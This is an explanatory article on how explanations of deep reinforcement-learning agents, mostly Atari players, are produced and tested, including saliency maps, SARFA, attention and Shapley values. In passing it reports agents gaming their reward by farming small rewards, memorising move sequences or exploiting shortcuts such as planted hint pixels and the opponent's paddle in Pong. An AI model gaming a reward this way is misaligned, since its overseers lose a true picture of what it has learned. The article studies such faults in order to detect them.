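# How the behaviour of deep reinforcement-learning agents is explained, and how the explanations compare

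## What is there to explain about a trained game-playing agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights to increase the reward. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists games, robotics, communication networks, finance and the tuning of large language models among the uses of deep reinforcement learning.

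Training produces a long list of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal why the agent turns left at a given moment. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to find the reasons and present them in a form people can use. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreement on how to classify them.

### A junction in Ms. Pac-Man

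A moment from the video game Ms. Pac-Man is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots while ghosts give chase. According to the entry *Ms. Pac-Man* on the website Arcade History, a dot in the Atari 2600 version scores 10 points, and an energy pill, which makes the ghosts edible for a while, scores 50.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, which includes where Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts are and which dots remain. An *action* is a joystick command. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and in Atari games it is usually the change in the score. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

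Suppose that she stands at a junction and a time limit will end the game after three more moves. Three dots lie in a row to the left. The corridor to the right is empty except for an energy pill, which she would reach on her third move. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, for example, going left is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 27.1 and going right is worth 0.81 × 50 = 40.5.

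Those two totals are *Q-values*. A Q-value belongs to a state and an action together: it is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value goes right, so the state as a whole is worth 40.5 to it. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which comes to 0 for going right and −13.4 for going left. (If the policy involves chance, the value of the state is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.)

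A real agent might well go left. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every positive reward with 1 during training because scores differ so much from game to game, and many later researchers have done something similar. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that such an agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. At the junction, a dot and a pill now count the same, so going left is worth 2.71, going right is worth 0.81, and the preference flips. A spectator who knew only the rules of the game would attribute the left turn to bad play, but it results from a decision the researchers made before training began.

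### From screen to action

The agent that Mnih and colleagues built is a *deep Q-network*, or DQN, a neural network that estimates Q-values from screen images. Its input is the Atari picture, 210 pixels high and 160 wide, 60 times a second, rather than a list of ghosts and dots. The program turns each frame grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames into a block of 28,224 numbers. A single frame shows where a ghost is, but a stack also makes it possible to detect which way the ghost is moving, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Under what Castro describes as the current default settings, the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so one stack covers about a quarter of a second of play.

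The block of numbers passes through layers that respond to small patches of the picture, then through layers that combine those responses to produce one Q-value for each available action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the code for such a network. For a game with six actions, the network returns six Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest, apart from occasional random moves that let it explore.

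The network learns Q-values from rewards and its own later estimates, without being given the correct values. Suppose that, at the junction with ordinary scoring, its estimate for going right is 30. The agent goes right and scores nothing, and the network's estimate for the best action in the new state is 45. The training target for the first estimate is then the reward plus the discounted later estimate, 0 + 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, and the program adjusts the weights to move the first estimate from 30 towards 40.5. Over millions of frames, such updates spread the effect of the pill's reward back along the corridor to the estimates at the junction.

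### Why so much of the evidence comes from Atari

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wrote software for testing learning agents on games from an old Atari console. It takes joystick commands and returns the screen and the change in score, in the same way for dozens of games, and can run them at up to 6,000 frames a second. They chose Atari games because the games are varied, hard enough to interest people, and made by outsiders, so no researcher had shaped the tasks to suit a favourite method. The first DQN played seven of the games, beat all earlier learning methods on six and surpassed an expert human player on three. *Agent57* (2020) later outperformed the standard human benchmark.

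The test bed remains among the most used, partly because everybody understands it. Castro reports that some researchers now call it "saturated", but resists the word because of this continued use. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) still treats ten of the games as a challenge, because they require difficult exploration or give the reward long after the actions that earned it.

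For research on explanation the great attraction is that the behaviour is in plain view. Anyone can watch Ms. Pac-Man run into a ghost and ask why, and volunteers need no training to follow what they see. (Castro remarks that reviewers are likelier to know video games than the control of stratospheric balloons.)

But watching an agent play can mislead. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. They also note that the original console had no source of randomness. Each game started in the same state and unfolded in the same way, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. It would be wrong to explain such an agent's moves as dodging enemies, even if that matched what happened on screen. To prevent memorisation from working, they proposed "sticky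 actions", which make the console repeat the previous action at random moments. A study that doesn't use sticky actions must also rule out memorisation as an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

### What makes an agent harder to explain than an image classifier

When an image classifier outputs "cat", the photograph's label shows whether it was right, and an explanation that points to the sofa is at least a warning sign. An agent's turn in a maze has no such label. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) describe this lack of labelled correct answers as a particular obstacle to testing explanations of agents. They add that agents are trained to maximise the total reward over a whole game, with each action only a means to that end.

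Mnih and colleagues mention that a reward can come thousands of time steps after the action that led to it. An agent may therefore turn left for the sake of a reward that it has not yet received and that the screen does not show.

Q-values also make choices difficult to explain, because they combine how good the situation is with how good the action is. Suppose that, at the junction, she were certain to get another 100 points whatever she did. The Q-values would rise to 140.5 and 127.1, but the advantages would not change. An explanation of the 140.5 would be mostly about the 100 points, which did not affect the choice.

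In real agents, the differences between action values can be tiny compared with the value of the state. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a variant of DQN on the submarine game Seaquest and found an average state value of about 15, while the gap between the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04, less than a third of one per cent of that value. In many states the choice of action hardly matters. They observe that in the racing game Enduro, for example, steering left or right makes a difference only when a collision is close. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, conclude that minor changes in the estimates can quickly change which action ranks highest. In such cases, there may be no better explanation for the agent's choice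 than that two estimates were nearly equal.

The estimates are also often wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues found that DQN predicted higher returns than it achieved in all 57 games they tested. Gajcin and Dusparic note in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that Q-values are an agent's own approximations and are difficult to compare between agents. An explanation that reports "the agent expects 40 points" can thus describe the agent's estimate accurately even when that estimate is a poor forecast of the score.

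### The questions an explanation may answer

"Why did it do that?" covers several different requests, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

| Question | What it means at the junction |
|---|---|
| What did the agent look at? | Which parts of the screen, if altered, would shift the network's output? |
| Why not another action? | What did going right offer that going left did not? |
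| What would have changed the action? | Would a ghost in the right-hand corridor have sent her left? |
| What does the agent expect? | Which rewards make up the 40.5, and when do they arrive? |
| What is it after? | Did training reward dots, captured ghosts or mere survival? |
| What does it do in general? | How does it behave at other junctions and over whole games? |

"Looks at" and "after" are shorthand. An agent "looks at" a ghost if the ghost's pixels affect the network's output, and it is "after" whatever its reward function rewarded in training. Asking what an agent looks at or is after can still uncover real faults. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues examined some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that kept failing to avoid ghosts. The agents appeared to be tracking the corridors, whose appearance changes as Ms. Pac-Man eats the dots,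 and ignoring the ghosts.

A *local explanation* accounts for one decision, and a *global explanation* describes the policy as a whole. The last question in the table calls for a global explanation, and the first three usually call for local ones. Saulières places explanations of a stretch of play between the two, since they cover a sequence of actions and their results.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account, made after training, of an agent that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to give the agent a policy that people can read directly, such as a short set of rules. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the agent, it can describe the agent incorrectly.

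### True to the agent, or helpful to a person

*Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produces the agent's behaviour. *Usefulness* is the degree to which it improves a person's or a program's performance on a task, such as predicting or repairing the agent. An explanation can have one and completely lack the other, but definitions of explainability tend to require both. Towers and colleagues, for instance, start from a definition that combines an accurate description of a model's inner workings with a presentation that users can understand.

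An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man might head for the nearest uneaten dot and ignore the ghosts. In ordinary play the ghosts mostly trail behind Ms. Pac-Man through corridors she has already cleared, so pursuing dots also carries her away from the ghosts. A spectator who is told that the agent runs from ghosts will predict most of its turns correctly, even though the statement is false. A second spectator is given all the network's weights, which for the network in the textbook, with the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man, are about 1.7 million numbers. These weights contain everything that produces the behaviour, but the spectator cannot use them to predict any of the agent's turns.

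The first spectator's predictions happen to be right only while the ghosts stay behind the agent. If a ghost is between the agent and the nearest dot, the spectator will predict a retreat, but the agent will walk into the ghost. How useful an explanation is depends on the task and the range of situations, and a false explanation can be useful in exactly those situations where nothing goes wrong.

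*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses a related term, "actionability", for an explanation's power to affect human behaviour. Usefulness is the stricter standard, since an explanation may also affect behaviour for the worse.

### How researchers test explanations

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure explainability, and the tests used since then still measure different things.

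Computed measures need no human subjects. Cheng and colleagues describe the common way to measure fidelity, which is to remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops.

Opinion ratings record how clear or convincing people find an explanation. *XRL-Bench* (2024), which introduced a set of computed tests, warns that relying too much on human judgement rewards persuasiveness. Towers and colleagues later found that people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy.

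In task prediction, people predict the agent's next action. The test is easy to run and score, but Gyevnar and Towers caution that people may just be guessing well, and that one action out of thousands reveals little about a long-term plan.

In goal identification, people try to tell which reward function an agent was trained on. Towers and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four reward functions, one each for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible.

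In a repair test, a person or program uses the explanation to try to fix a faulty agent, and researchers measure whether the agent then plays better.

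## How is a saliency map of an Atari agent made?

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects the agent's output, usually as a coloured overlay on the game screen that is brightest where the effect is strongest. Making one requires choosing how to alter the screen and which change in the output to measure. The second choice is easy to overlook, but it matters because a map of everything that changes the Q-values may mostly show what makes the situation good or bad rather than what decided the action.

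### Gradients

The simplest method calculates how much a Q-value would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. For a state s₀ and an action a, the map is the gradient

w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s, taken at s = s₀,

with one entry per pixel. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain it as a straight-line approximation. Close to s₀ the network behaves like Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, so a large entry in w marks a pixel to which the Q-value is sensitive. One backward pass through the network yields every entry. Researchers also call these pictures Jacobian maps, after the mathematical name for a table of gradients. Wang and colleagues drew them for their variant of DQN, with separate maps for the state's value and for the advantages.

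Gradient maps are quick to compute but often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, attribute this to the fact that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes in any direction, including changes that no game would produce. For example, a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man moves or disappears, but it doesn't become one per cent brighter in a few scattered pixels.

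Several refinements are meant to make the map clearer, and Saulières lists uses of them on agents. Grad-CAM takes the grids of responses that a convolutional layer produces, weights each by its importance to the output, adds them together and keeps only the positive part. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image to make the map less speckled. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes "relevance" back through the network, layer by layer, using special rules. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method to track agents' attention patterns with measurements, whereas most earlier work relied on inspecting the maps by eye.

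### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with one large enough to mean something. They take the current frame, blur a small round region of it, run the agent on the altered frame and compare the outputs. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that peaks at the chosen point and fades to 0 within a few pixels. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If the ball in Pong lies under the mask, the blur smears it, and the agent has less information about where the ball is. A plain grey square would remove the ball too, but it would also add edges and a colour to which the network might respond.

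Their agents were not DQNs. Each had a network with two kinds of output: an "actor" that gives a preference u for every action, and a "critic" that gives an estimate V of the state's value. A function called the softmax turns the preferences into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. For a blur centred on pixel (i, j), the two scores are

policy score = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)² and value score = ½ (V − V′)²,

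where the dash marks the output for the blurred frame. The researchers did this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which on a frame of 80 by 80 pixels means 256 blurred copies. They then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the screen and added the policy score in blue and the value score in red.

The two colours only partly separate the agent's choice of action from its assessment of the situation. If a blur adds the same amount to every preference, the action probabilities don't change, but the policy score is still positive. The score uses preferences instead of probabilities because this produced sharper maps.

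One of their Pong agents beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent was carrying out a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. But the network also had a memory, and the blur affected only the current frame, so the agent may have been using the ball's position from earlier frames. When the researchers shrank the memory signal by 1 per cent, the effect on the policy was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, so this second explanation remains possible. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested interpretations of this kind and concluded that saliency maps are better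 for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

Other methods differ in what they hide and how they keep score. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe three that came from image classification:

- Occlusion sensitivity slides a solid square across the screen and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls.
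- RISE covers the screen with N random masks and scores each pixel by (1/pN) Σₖ Q(I × Mₖ) × Mₖ(pixel), where p is the chance that a cell of a mask leaves the picture visible. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is showing.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes various combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the patches that remain. The weights of that model become the map.

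### A test with planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reason. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent favoured, and trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. For control agents, they filled the hint pixels with random values, so those agents had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, and those of the agents with real hints centred on the hint pixels.

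The random hints were a valuable precaution. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that, in image classifiers, attribution methods marked watermarks as important whether or not training had made them informative, and that bright, high-contrast features scored highly regardless. A map that highlighted the hint pixels would therefore be weak evidence that the agent used them, unless the same method did not highlight them for an agent that had no use for them.

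The researchers also surveyed 31 students. The students watched videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and answered the same questions each time.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
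| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who picked the right agent rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 of the 31 also said that the cheating agent mainly used the hint pixels. The maps helped, but 13 students still did not pick the right agent, and everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain may have come from a second viewing. The fault was also unusually easy to show, because the hint pixels were in a fixed strip of the screen where nothing else happened. If an agent wrongly relied on the distance between two ghosts, for example, the fault would not stand out in this way.

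### Masking a whole object

People see ghosts and dots on the screen, and a glow spread over pixels doesn't always correspond to either. Iyer and colleagues therefore find the objects first, by sliding a small template picture of each kind of object across the screen until it matches. They paint over one object at a time with the background colour and compute

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a),

where sₒ is the screen without object o and a is the chosen action. Unlike a squared score, this one has a sign. A positive w means that the object raises the expected reward, and a negative w means that it lowers it, as a nearby ghost might.

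At the junction in Ms. Pac-Man, masking the energy pill would sharply reduce the Q-value of going right, so the pill would get a high positive score. Masking one of the dots on the left would not change that Q-value, so the dot would score zero. The map would show what made going right attractive, but not what the agent gave up by not going left.

The researchers tested the maps on 40 people. After watching a five-second clip of play, participants judged whether a set of maps came from that clip. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a second task they predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw object maps of the last frames were right 58.0 per cent of the time, and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The map group saw the maps instead of the screenshots, so they could not see the walls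 or tell what each object was. The maps did help with one clip, in which Ms. Pac-Man carried on down towards some dots. She did what 60 per cent of the map group predicted, while 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected her to turn left for a cherry.

### Separating the choice from the situation

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) starts with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with a bishop. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but the earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays. The paper's method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to score only what is relevant to the chosen move.

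It begins by applying the softmax to the Q-values, which gives each action a share:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

Let â be the chosen action and s′ the altered state. The *specificity* term is the fall in that action's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If every Q-value drops by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

The *relevance* term checks whether the alteration has also reshuffled the other actions. SARFA leaves out â, works out the shares of the remaining actions before and after, and measures the gap between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. It converts D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), and combines the terms as

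S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0), so it takes the first. Occlusion A changes the Q-values to (1, 0, −1), occlusion B changes them to (1, 2, 0), and occlusion C changes them to (2, 1, 3). Occlusion C could have this effect if it hid a ghost that was blocking the way to a reward.

| Occlusion | New Q-values | Half the squared change | Fall in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
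|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| C | (2, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

The squared change ranks A above B because A changes three estimates and B only two. That ranking is reasonable as a measure of what affects the agent's estimates. But A lowers all three equally, so the agent would still take the first action, whereas B would make it switch to the second. A's SARFA score is zero because the actions' shares do not change. For B, the first action's share falls from 0.665 to 0.245, so Δp is 0.42, and the other two actions' shares shift only slightly relative to each other, so K is 0.94.

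The object score of Iyer and colleagues can't distinguish A from B, since the chosen Q-value falls by 1 in both cases. It also misses C completely, although C would change the action too. SARFA detects C but lowers its score, because hiding the ghost reorders the actions the agent didn't take (K falls to 0.55). This penalty is questionable, since if the agent avoided the third action because of the ghost, the ghost is a large part of the reason for its choice.

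SARFA's scores also depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose an agent has only two actions and their Q-values differ by 0.04, the average gap Wang and colleagues found between the top two actions in Seaquest. The actions' shares are then 0.51 and 0.49. An occlusion that swapped the two values would change the action but score only 0.04, so a faint spot on one map may matter as much as a bright spot on another.

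### Chess puzzles as evidence

For Atari, Puri and colleagues showed example maps from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, in which SARFA's maps are visibly more focused than the blur method's. Their measurements come from chess, where they gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-strength players (rated 1600 to 2000), with either no map or a map that one of three methods made for the program's move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
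|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps raised the success rate by almost 16 percentage points, while both older kinds lowered it, so a map that highlights the wrong pieces seems to be worse than no map. The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better" than no map, but its own figures contradict this.

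The players were looking for the right move, however, and a map of a strong program's move works as a hint. The study shows that SARFA makes good hints. It doesn't show that the players understood the program any better, and Stockfish, which searches through possible moves with hand-built rules for judging positions, is not a deep reinforcement-learning agent. (Towers and colleagues later tested SARFA on such agents, by asking people to identify an agent's goal.)

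In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the majority's choices better than the other two methods' maps did, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Huber and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with human reasoning, and a program may choose the same move for different reasons.

Puri and colleagues also list limits that apply to most methods of this family. These methods remove things from the state, so they cannot show that an empty square mattered. They can produce impossible states, such as Pong without a paddle. They also alter one feature at a time, which gives wrong results when features interact.

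### Attention built into the agent

Another approach is to design the network so that a map comes out of its ordinary operation. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, put a bottleneck between the part of the network that processes the screen and the part that chooses the action. The first part produces a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location has a "key", a list of numbers used for matching, and a "value", a list of numbers that carries information. The second part sends out a "query" q, and the network computes

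match(i, j) = Σₗ qₗ Kₗ(i, j)
A(i, j) = exp match(i, j) / Σ exp match
answer = Σ A(i, j) V(i, j),

where K and V are the keys and values and the last two sums run over all locations. The weights A add up to 1, and they are the map. The second part of the network receives only the answer, a weighted average of the values, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The agent sends four queries at each step.

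The attention bottleneck didn't harm play. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407 per cent of human level, compared with 285 per cent for a comparable network without attention. Some maps highlighted empty space, which methods that remove objects cannot do. In Space Invaders, the attention weights were concentrated on a spot on each side of the ship, and when a bullet crossed one of these spots, the agent dodged the other way.

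Mott and colleagues checked the maps in two ways. First, they pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest at a place and time where none ever appears, and the weights moved to it. The agent turned towards the fish, fired and turned away, then came back to fire again because the pasted fish did not die. Second, they deleted every weight smaller than a tenth of the largest, and the agent's scores in four games did not fall. The second check is stronger because it shows that the agent doesn't need the regions that are dark on the map. It doesn't show what information the agent uses from the bright regions, because each location in the grid already mixes information from the surrounding pixels and from earlier frames.

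In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a smaller change to a standard Atari network. They added a module that computes a weight for each location and multiplies the network's features there by that weight. To draw the map, they shade the area of the screen that feeds each location in proportion to that location's weight. One version played about as well as the original network but gave coarse maps. Another gave crisp maps but played worse, scoring 866 in BeamRider compared with the original's 6,949.

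They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. No design did best overall, and by one measure the crisp version did worse than chance on Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Even a close match would be weak evidence of fidelity, because an agent need not look where people look. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) warns more generally that attention weights often disagree with gradient-based measures, and that very different weights can lead to the same output.

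### Sharing the credit among features

Suppose that two ghosts block a corridor. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks the way, so a method that removes one object at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination. If v(C) is the result when only the features in the set C are present, feature i among n features receives

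φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum covers every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in it. This amounts to adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the difference that i makes when it arrives. Each ghost makes all the difference if it comes first and none if it comes second, so each gets half the credit. The shares always add up to the total effect, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.

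For an agent, the hard part is deciding what v should measure. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that different choices give different answers. They imagine a driver who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise. The sign completely explains the driver's behaviour, but it contributes nothing to the result because both routes are equally short.

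They make a similar point about value estimates with a small grid in which the best move is always north. The expected return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row. Without knowing the agent's position, the prediction is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row's Shapley value is −0.5. Yet knowing the row doesn't change what the agent does or earns, because it goes north from every square.

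*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines separate explanations for behaviour, predictions and outcomes. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of the action, averaged over the states the agent visits that share the known features. For predictions, it is the average value estimate over the same states. For outcomes, it is the return the agent would get if it acted on those features alone in the current state and normally afterwards. An outcome score can be negative. For example, in a taxi game from the 2023 paper, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the expected return, because an agent that knew only the destination was more likely to drive there with an empty cab.

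The cost of all this is severe. The number of combinations doubles with every feature. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares has 65,536, and the 28,224 numbers that a DQN receives would make an exact calculation impossible. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. It learns by minimising the average of

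[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ ]²

over many states and sets C, where φ̂ᵢ is the predicted value for feature i, the sum covers the features in C, and v(∅) is the result with no features known. In a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also settled down in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where nobody can compute the true values to check the answer. That is still far from an Atari screen, and the researchers name user studies as a necessary next step.

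### Attribution for other kinds of agent

Recent work has extended these ideas beyond Atari. *ReShap* (2026) attributes decisions to the features of the state in settings with many features and several actions. *ARB4WM* (2026) covers patches of a robot arm's camera image and scores each patch by how far the average action shifts, because the arm has no short list of actions over which to take a softmax. It also measures properties of the maps, such as the share of the saliency that falls on the target the arm should reach.

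*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses two methods to look for features that matter across a whole treatment policy. The first cuts an input's connections to the network and measures the effect, such as the change in patients' probability of survival in the model. The second shuffles the values of one feature between patients and counts how often the recommended treatment changes. Because the first method measures an outcome and the second measures behaviour, a feature could rank high on one list and low on the other without either list being wrong.

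## Do saliency maps show what the agent relies on?

A saliency map shows how strongly different parts of the input affect a network's output, but people usually infer more from it. If the map of a Breakout screen is brightest at a gap in the wall of bricks, a viewer may conclude that the agent is aiming for the gap, and that it would aim for a gap anywhere else too. That conclusion can be wrong even when the map is accurate. The map may also be inaccurate, since different methods mark different pixels on the same screen. Researchers have tested the conclusions mainly by changing the game, and the maps mainly by computing scores.

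### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents. Eleven of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about what an agent was doing. These papers always took a bright area to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims were backed by further experimental evidence.

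One of the three concerned Ms. Pac-Man. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra dot beside a path it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the dot and kept making its old moves.

Some of the other claims would be hard to check. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is not clear what observation would count against that. An experiment can contradict a claim that is split into three parts, as Atrey and colleagues recommend: which objects are bright in the saliency map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. In Breakout, for example, the bricks are bright, the agent has supposedly learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

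### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blurring the ball to make a saliency map changes the image but not the ball's position in the game, which produces a screen the console would never draw. The network was not trained on such screens, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the state of the game and had the game render the new screen. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The change has to leave the concept being tested intact. Sliding the whole wall of bricks sideways preserves the tunnel, so an agent that recognises tunnels should still respond to the tunnel. Teleporting the player changes several relevant things at once, so an experimenter couldn't tell which one caused the response.

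The agents learned with A2C, a method that trains an actor and a critic together. The researchers made gradient, blur and object saliency maps for each altered state.

The first case was the Breakout tunnel, which was bright in the saliency map of the original frame. The tunnel became less bright when the researchers slid the bricks to the left, and brighter when they slid them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so "the agent aims at tunnels" fails as a general explanation. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the screen, in which case the map would be accurate and only the explanation too broad.

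The second case came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character, so the agent may have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways and compared the change in the agent's reward with the change in the score's brightness on the map over 1,000 time steps.

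| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

These correlations are weak. Even 0.274 means that one quantity accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the other. (The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one alteration. Its own table shows the opposite, with only the fixed score insignificant, but that doesn't make them any stronger.)

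All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, while the score stayed about as bright in the saliency maps as before. So the maps correctly showed that the displayed score affected the agent, but they didn't show how the agent used it or which alterations would do the most harm.

In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the saliency maps as they came closer, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers first measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and they report no correlation. The figures for the object maps are mixed, with some enemies brighter when near and others when far. But for the blur maps, their table shows correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. These are weak but clearly different from zero, and they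 match the impression that enemies are brighter when closer.

The researchers then moved the enemies. The correlations for the object maps shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and only one of the five for the blur maps (−0.13) was statistically significant. Someone viewing the blur maps would therefore have seen a real pattern, but distance was probably not its main cause. The experiment is evidence against one interpretation of the maps, but it does not show that the maps misrepresent the agent, because it did not measure whether the agent avoided nearby enemies.

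These cases show that readings like those in the survey can fail, and that it takes an experiment to find out whether they do. The cases cover only two games and one kind of agent, so they cannot show how often such readings fail. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes of this sort would work poorly on agents with a memory.

### Two later experiments, with different results

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clear failure in Pong. Their agents, trained with PPO, another actor-critic method, scored well. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play, the agent could no longer catch the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to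 the ball's height, and the agent had learned to use it.
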